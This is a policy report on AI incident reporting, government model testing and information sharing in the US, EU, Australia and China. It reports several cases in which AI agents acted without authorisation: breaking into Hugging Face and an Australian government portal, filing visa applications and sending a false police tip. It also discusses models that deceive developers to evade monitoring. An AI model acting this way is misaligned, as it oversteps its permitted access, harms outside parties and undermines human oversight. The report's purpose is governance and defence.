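CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. In a letter dated 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let publication continue where possible (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supports the NSA's involvement but argues that open findings help other researchers. He also credits CAISI's published work on Chinese models with helping American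 businesses avoid unsafe products.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train models on them and the scores would mean less. Detailed results could show criminals which model to steal, or reveal a software flaw before anyone had fixed it. Companies are also more likely to share an unreleased model if officials protect their trade secrets, and the order promises confidentiality.

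These reasons don't explain why the rules for taking part should be secret. Forlini could not find out whether the White House was protecting national security or avoiding outside comment. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. Being chosen as a partner is also commercially valuable, because early access to a strong model helps a firm find flaws in its own systems and build products. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) fear that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start.

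AISI's reports suggest a workable compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. The institute has published how many steps its cyber range has, how often each model finished it and what the test leaves out. Other experts can use this information to question a conclusion drawn from ten runs, but it doesn't help anyone break into a network.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes checks that could stay secret. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with relevant experience, and they don't rely on AI companies for funding. Government agencies would keep the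 final decision. Commerce's standards institute would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

This would improve on the present arrangement, especially in catching technical errors such as a setup fault that makes a task impossible to pass. But many of these centres depend on the Pentagon for funding, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. An extra assessor would also take time, though reviewing the standards once or twice a year would not use up any of the 30 days available for each model.

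### Budgets and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Lee and Hedlin's figures put the share at about one-sixth. Britain spends more on its institute even though American companies build more of the leading models.

The comparison leaves out the NSA, whose spending on model tests is not public. The NSA may have far more computing power and more skilled hackers than CAISI. But the order assigns the NSA to assess cyber capability, so its resources don't make up for a shortage of people testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

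CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The Associated Press describes the centre as tiny and reports that other staff have left too. This turnover matters because testers need time to learn how a developer's models behave, and a company can replace its best model within a few months.

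The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while supporters think a closer connection to the president could bring more money and attention, and both could be right. If the centre published its methods and main results on a fixed schedule, outsiders would at least notice if a report were missing.

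### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

A visiting tester usually sees the version the company supplies, for as long as the company allows. An embedded evaluator could look at each new version, including undisclosed models, when staff start using it, and check that the company releases the version the government tested. By being there every day, the evaluator might also notice that a team had stopped reading a model's logs, which no capability test would reveal.

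How much evaluators help depends on the terms they work under. If the company chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, they have a reason to soften their criticism. They also need access to internal records and enough computing power to run their own tests. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and have legal powers. The AI companies' commitments are voluntary, so either company could withdraw.

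The evaluators would also need permission to tell officials what they find. Without it, the companies would learn more about their own models, but government assessors would still have to wait for the companies to report.

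## What developers must report to governments

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that its model caused harm, nearly caused harm or acted without authorization. Such reports can inform officials who have no tester inside the company and can cover behaviour that did not appear in testing. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires developers to report an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. The European Union and three American states do have reporting laws.

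### The four laws compared

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
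| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
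| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Essentially as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A critical safety incident is any of four events:

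- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. This means one incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evded control.
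- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can require a developer to report to these states before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole the parameters of even the most capable model, for example, its developer would not have to report the theft to them until somebody was hurt.

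The state fines are small and apply only to large developers, meaning those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller developers must report too, but they face no fine under these provisions if they don't. Safe Superintelligence, which presumably earns little, could train a model above the threshold and conceal an incident without being fined under them.

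The EU's fines are much larger, but the EU could not impose them on these developers until 2 August 2026. Its code of practice, published in 2025, sets more exact deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

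California law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty, but officials must agree to any schedule other than every three months. These summaries can cover undisclosed models, and they may help an assessor more than the incident reports will.

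Incident reports and internal-use summaries may not reach the people who write national threat assessments. California's act expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see. New York's office may share both. Neither state will publish the documents themselves, but California will publish anonymised totals annually from 2027 and New York from 2028.

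### What a compute threshold catches and misses

The federal government once had its own reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to disclose who held the model's parameters and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

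The 2023 rule covered training that was planned or under way, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. None of the three state laws requires developers to report training at that stage. They use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only to decide which companies have duties.

Computing power has advantages as a test of whether a reporting law applies. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the amount from chips and electricity. A capability test would be a better measure of danger, but the developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had built the model.

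The weakness of these thresholds is that models of similar ability can take very different amounts of computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times the state threshold. Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same, took one-seventeenth of that threshold by Epoch's estimates, which also puts it below the EU's presumption. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 from below the state threshold after ln 5/ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years, but Kimi K2.5's developer did so in far less time.

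California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a company cannot escape the law by splitting one training run into stages. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model and removes its safeguards using little computing power apparently has no duty to report. The law also covers only models designed for general use, so it leaves out specialised biology models like those the 2023 order singled out.

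California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review every year the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not know it had anything to report until four days later, on 20 July, when it found that its own agents were probably responsible.

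OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, published its report and let METR investigate, but California received no mandatory report. State officials said the incident fell short of the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Their conclusion is understandable given the wording of the law. The break-in caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception, and an official relying on it would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

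If the incident had qualified and OpenAI's finding of 20 July had started the reporting period, California's deadline would have been 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July.

The EU's reporting requirements are less clear. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta doubt that the act required OpenAI to report the attack, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The investigation may settle whether OpenAI had to report. GovAI adds that the EU's rules don't require incidents to be independently investigated, or developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

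Hugging Face was one case among many. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which their agents acted without authorisation. About half affected an outside party. He counts over 80 cases himself, though his company sells protection against such incidents. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws, so a regulator relying on those laws alone could have received no mandatory reports all summer.

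This is the best argument for extending the laws to near misses, as GovAI proposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines these as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. For a risk without precedent, they are often the only events available to count. It is hard to decide how near a miss must be before developers have to report it. An agent may try and fail to make a forbidden network connection thousands of times a day, and a duty to report each attempt would make the serious cases hard to find.

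### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the government in mid-September, 84 days after the breach, through a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, and the available evidence suggested that the agent had not obtained citizens' personal data.

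About 50 days of the delay passed before OpenAI noticed, and its decision to wait added only about a month. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total from 84 days to about 57, and California's 15-day deadline would have cut it to about 69. Anthropic likewise took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, then notified the police within about two weeks.

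A reporting deadline does not speed up detection. For that, developers have to monitor their agents and keep reliable logs, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must preserve. Victims also lose evidence through delay. Organisations often keep security logs for 90 days, according to a TechRadar article, which in this case would have left Australian investigators six days to save the earliest records.

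California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still investigating could claim that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York's can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The Australian government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in the Guardian. Among them, the government is to consider mandatory reporting within set times, including for cyber incidents that involve autonomous agents. It will also consider six obligations for AI companies:

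- maintain safety controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessment of models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules

Under other recommendations, officials are to consider criminal penalties for gross non-compliance and a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence could apply to a developer that neglected reasonable precautions and whose model then acted harmfully. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator. But the government agreed only to consider a reporting duty, so its acceptance of the review did not itself oblige OpenAI to report any future breach.

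### What Washington has asked for since September

On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four layers of protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls and an outside auditor, with an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

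From 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The federal government took a firmer tone on incident reporting in October. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, created four days earlier, responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the Force's statement named no enforcement mechanism or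 penalty.

A reporting requirement needs a legal basis, and the Force didn't cite one. It adopted its charter on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting system. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, gave an interview about the visa case, and MeriTalk (2026) wrote that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. The Force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

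On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, with the widest definition of an incident so far. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The practices also define a near miss and give developers channels for reporting both to the agencies. They ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and find the cause before restarting a system.

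The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would probably both count as control incidents. A case in which an agent misbehaved mainly because an outsider gave it hostile instructions would not, even if the damage were the same. An assessor who counted only control incidents would therefore miss a good deal of misuse.

Developers can ignore the practices without breaking any law. State law could change that, because California and New York may both accept compliance with a federal standard, which can be a guidance document, in place of their own incident rules if the standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then failed to meet it would be violating state law.

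Officials have also pointed to existing laws. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, expects to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But lawyers quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warn that the product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and when an AI agent acts on its own, there may be no person who intended the access.

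Congress could create the missing duty to report. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that a July bill promoted by Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off. Michael has warned against leaving the matter to legislators. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he told a conference in November that 535 of them could write a regulation that would "kill the industry", and that he promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories.

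The administration then tried to reassure companies. At a meeting on 12 November, the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, so its details need confirmation. In early December, officials met AI companies about the accord. iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that the oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to judge compliance.

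In early December 2026, the EU's act and California's SB 53 had legal force, and New York's and Illinois's laws were a few weeks from taking effect. The accord, the Force's October statement, the incident practices and the November advice created no enforceable duty to report.

### Fines, immunity and candour

A candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as the law allows.

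Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company E in lawsuits, penalties and lost business. If it conceals the incident, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and the company then pays E plus a fine F for concealment. Concealing costs p(E + F) on average, so a company that cared only about money would report when:

F > E(1 − p)/p

If E is $20 million and p is 25%, the fine has to exceed $60 million, far above any fine in the state laws. If partial immunity cuts E to $2 million, the fine only has to exceed $6 million. If better detection also raises p to 75%, the threshold falls to about $670,000, and California's $1 million fine would be large enough. A government that relies on fines, immunity or detection alone has to make that measure very strong.

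The best-known evidence for giving immunity to people who report comes from aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection excludes crimes and accidents. The FAA first tried collecting the reports itself, but pilots distrusted an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over. NASA removes names before sharing anything, and it has received well over a million reports.

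This suggests that who receives the reports matters as much as the promise of leniency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, also treats whether a regulator or another agency runs the system as a basic design question. The comparison with pilots is limited, because a pilot reports a personal mistake and mainly fears losing a licence, while an AI company has shareholders, competitors and possibly thousands of potential plaintiffs to consider. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report won't do much to hide its identity.

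Data protection offers some evidence that penalties increase reporting. In May 2018 European law began requiring organisations to report many personal-data breaches within 72 hours or face heavy fines. The UK's regulator received about 13,800 reports in 2018–19, up from about 3,300 the year before, according to its annual report. The duty produced more reports, but the totals don't measure how candid they were.

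Most proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends both, along with reports from the public. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and piloting safe harbours (limited legal protection) for companies that report early and frankly. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, and checks that companies have fixed what went wrong. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

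Immunity can easily go too far. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would protect a company that was merely careless, even if it never reported the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

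A narrower bargain that protects the report but not the conduct it describes looks better. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs can't use a company's report as evidence against it, but they can still sue over the breach using other evidence. For AI, a law could add a large fine for concealment and deny protection to companies that report late. The November advice is weaker in one important respect, because a federal task force can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

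### Employees who report

Employees make it more likely that a concealed incident will be discovered. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

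Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must give the employee who made a disclosure monthly updates, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter, except any director the employee accuses.

The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections for AI developers' staff is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices an agent's strange traffic in the logs might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law may still help. Illinois also bans retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel, but New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

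The narrow definition of an incident also limits this protection. Suppose an employee in California had learned in August about the access to Medicare's portal and wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI's silence probably didn't violate SB 53, because the event wasn't a critical safety incident. To be protected, the employee would have had to argue that a minor breach of a statistics website revealed a substantial danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and would have risked losing their job if that argument failed.

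## Voluntary sharing among companies, agencies and states

Few AI incidents meet the definitions in the reporting laws, so other companies and governments often hear of a problem only if the developer chooses to tell them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, distinguishes sharing from reporting. A report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after a defined event. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and can include warnings about events that haven't happened yet.

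### What has to be settled first

Suppose a company finds that a series of harmless-looking questions gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Other companies' models may have the same weakness. If the company sends them the exact questions, they can test their own models the same day, but if the message leaks, so does a working attack. A general description is safer to send, but the other companies would find it harder to use.

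The company also has to control where the warning goes next. Cybersecurity teams do this by labelling messages under a "traffic light protocol". Red limits a message to the people who receive it directly, amber to their organisations and any clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. Clear allows publication. The labels have no legal force, so competitors usually want a contract too.

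A contract doesn't bind courts or outsiders. If rivals discuss unreleased models, competition authorities could suspect them of agreeing to delay those models. A plaintiff could use a warning as proof that the sender knew about a flaw. If the warning goes to a government agency, a journalist or competitor could request it under freedom-of-information law. A company that shares its lawyers' analysis may lose the right to keep it out of court.

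### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws in models, such as ways to get past a model's refusals or corrupt its training data.
- Threats: people trying to break into or tamper with a model, and the methods they use.
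- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage, which did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents but do not include briefing a government.

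The Forum published a progress update in February 2026. In its May brief, it called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. The brief doesn't describe the improvements or give the number of warnings the companies exchanged, and the Forum has an interest in presenting its scheme well. The scheme may have prevented some misuse, but an assessor can't tell how much.

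Governments don't receive information through this arrangement yet, though the Forum says it is exploring the idea. Members can brief officials separately, and four of the six let CAISI test their models. But a warning that one member gives another may not reach any government.

Unlike GovAI, the Forum would leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary sharing. It argues that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. That concern is reasonable, but under the Forum's arrangement six companies receive evidence about near misses and the people who write threat assessments do not. The Forum could send officials quarterly totals for each category, without company names, which would at least show a trend.

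### Information-sharing centres and the 2015 act

Cybersecurity has a much longer record of sharing between competitors. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the financial industry opened one the next year. A bank that detects an attack can send details to the centre, such as the address of the attacker's server. The centre can then alert other members without naming the bank, and they can block the address within minutes.

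Warnings about AI models are often harder to use. A company that hears about a dangerous ability in a rival's model has nothing to block. It has to test its own models for the same ability, which could take weeks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies much of the legal protection they need. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it protects companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with one another. It also exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests, preserves legal privilege and trade secrets, and lets federal agencies use it only for cybersecurity.

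The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". These terms cover some of the Forum's three categories better than others. The middle column below is an interpretation of the act's definitions that no court has confirmed.

| Forum category | Does the 2015 act protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Mostly yes | An attempt to steal a model's parameters is an ordinary cyberattack |
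| Vulnerabilities | Sometimes | A way past a model's refusals may not count as a flaw in a computer system's security |
| Capabilities of concern | Mostly no | A model's skill at biology is not a cyber threat |

A stopgap funding bill extended the act's protections, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026, until 11 December. They had already lapsed twice. The original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to restore the protections. They lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, until President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

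MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate's version has stalled. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, partly because Democrats are due to take over both chambers. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). He would lose the chair when the Senate changes hands, which could make renewal easier next year.

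It is unclear how much the protections matter. Wiley Rein credits the act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, as it did, so the six-week lapse is weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do.

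Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will share. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security runs a free service that passes threat indicators automatically between computers. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the act was in force, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

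### What Gold Eagle does

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for such flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, and taking part is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

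According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that people have found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

Removing duplicate reports matters because many people run the same models on the same software. If 40 companies each report the same flaw, an official who counts reports would mistake one problem for 40.

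Gold Eagle can't order anyone to repair a flaw. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protection matters because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. Companies may also worry about the Pentagon's role, because the NSA, a Pentagon agency, uses software flaws to break into foreign networks as well as to protect American ones. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to give some help in deciding which flaws to repair first.

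Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 act. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the programme would be fundamentally at risk if the act expired, Federal News Network reports.

Threat assessors could learn from Gold Eagle how many serious flaws AI is finding and how quickly operators repair them, which would help with the repair indicator in the earlier cyberattack example. They would learn much less about the models, because a company could submit every flaw its unreleased model found without describing the model or saying that it existed.

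### What governments can tell the laboratories

Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit a laboratory's staff, or which questions a weapons scientist would ask a model. Laboratories need this information to protect their models and design good tests, but much of it is classified.

An employee can read classified American material only with a security clearance, a work-related reason to see it and an approved place to read it. Clearances can take months and are generally limited to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Even a cleared employee can't explain a classified warning to uncleared colleagues, who may be the only people able to change the model.

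Agencies can share a warning without exposing its source by leaving out how they learned it. A security team told to "check tonight for logins from this address" can act without knowing the source, while a warning that "foreign hackers are interested in AI companies" would be safe to release but nearly useless. The 2015 act requires procedures for giving classified indicators to people with security clearances and for declassifying indicators so that others can use them. The House's bill would require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, with protections for classified information.

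The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. It then gave the company a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could read and use without knowing the secrets behind it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy or medicine.

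### Testing institutes and a common reference

Governments also share information with one another. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes, including the American and British ones, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2025. China is not a member. Members run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their methods. This helps an assessor judge whether two countries' scores differ because of the models or because of the test setup.

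Results on unreleased models are harder to share because the company that supplied the model has to agree. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Other members had to wait for the published findings.

The *International AI Safety Report* reaches more governments, and about 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to its advisory panel. It gives officials who disagree about policy a common account of the evidence. But it summarises mostly published research, so officials can't learn much from it about undisclosed models. It also goes out of date quickly, because a new edition comes out only once a year.

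### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The two governments haven't publicly defined an incident. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. Two experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested other thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution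 expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would send an alert under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

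Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In its more cautious account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that both countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

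That meeting was separate from the dialogue session due by the end of the month, which the two sides set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published any results from it, so it is unclear whether the channel is working or what would trigger an alert.

### What a government has not been told

Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither government can share information about incidents that its companies have not disclosed. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and China divides responsibility for AI safety among several agencies.

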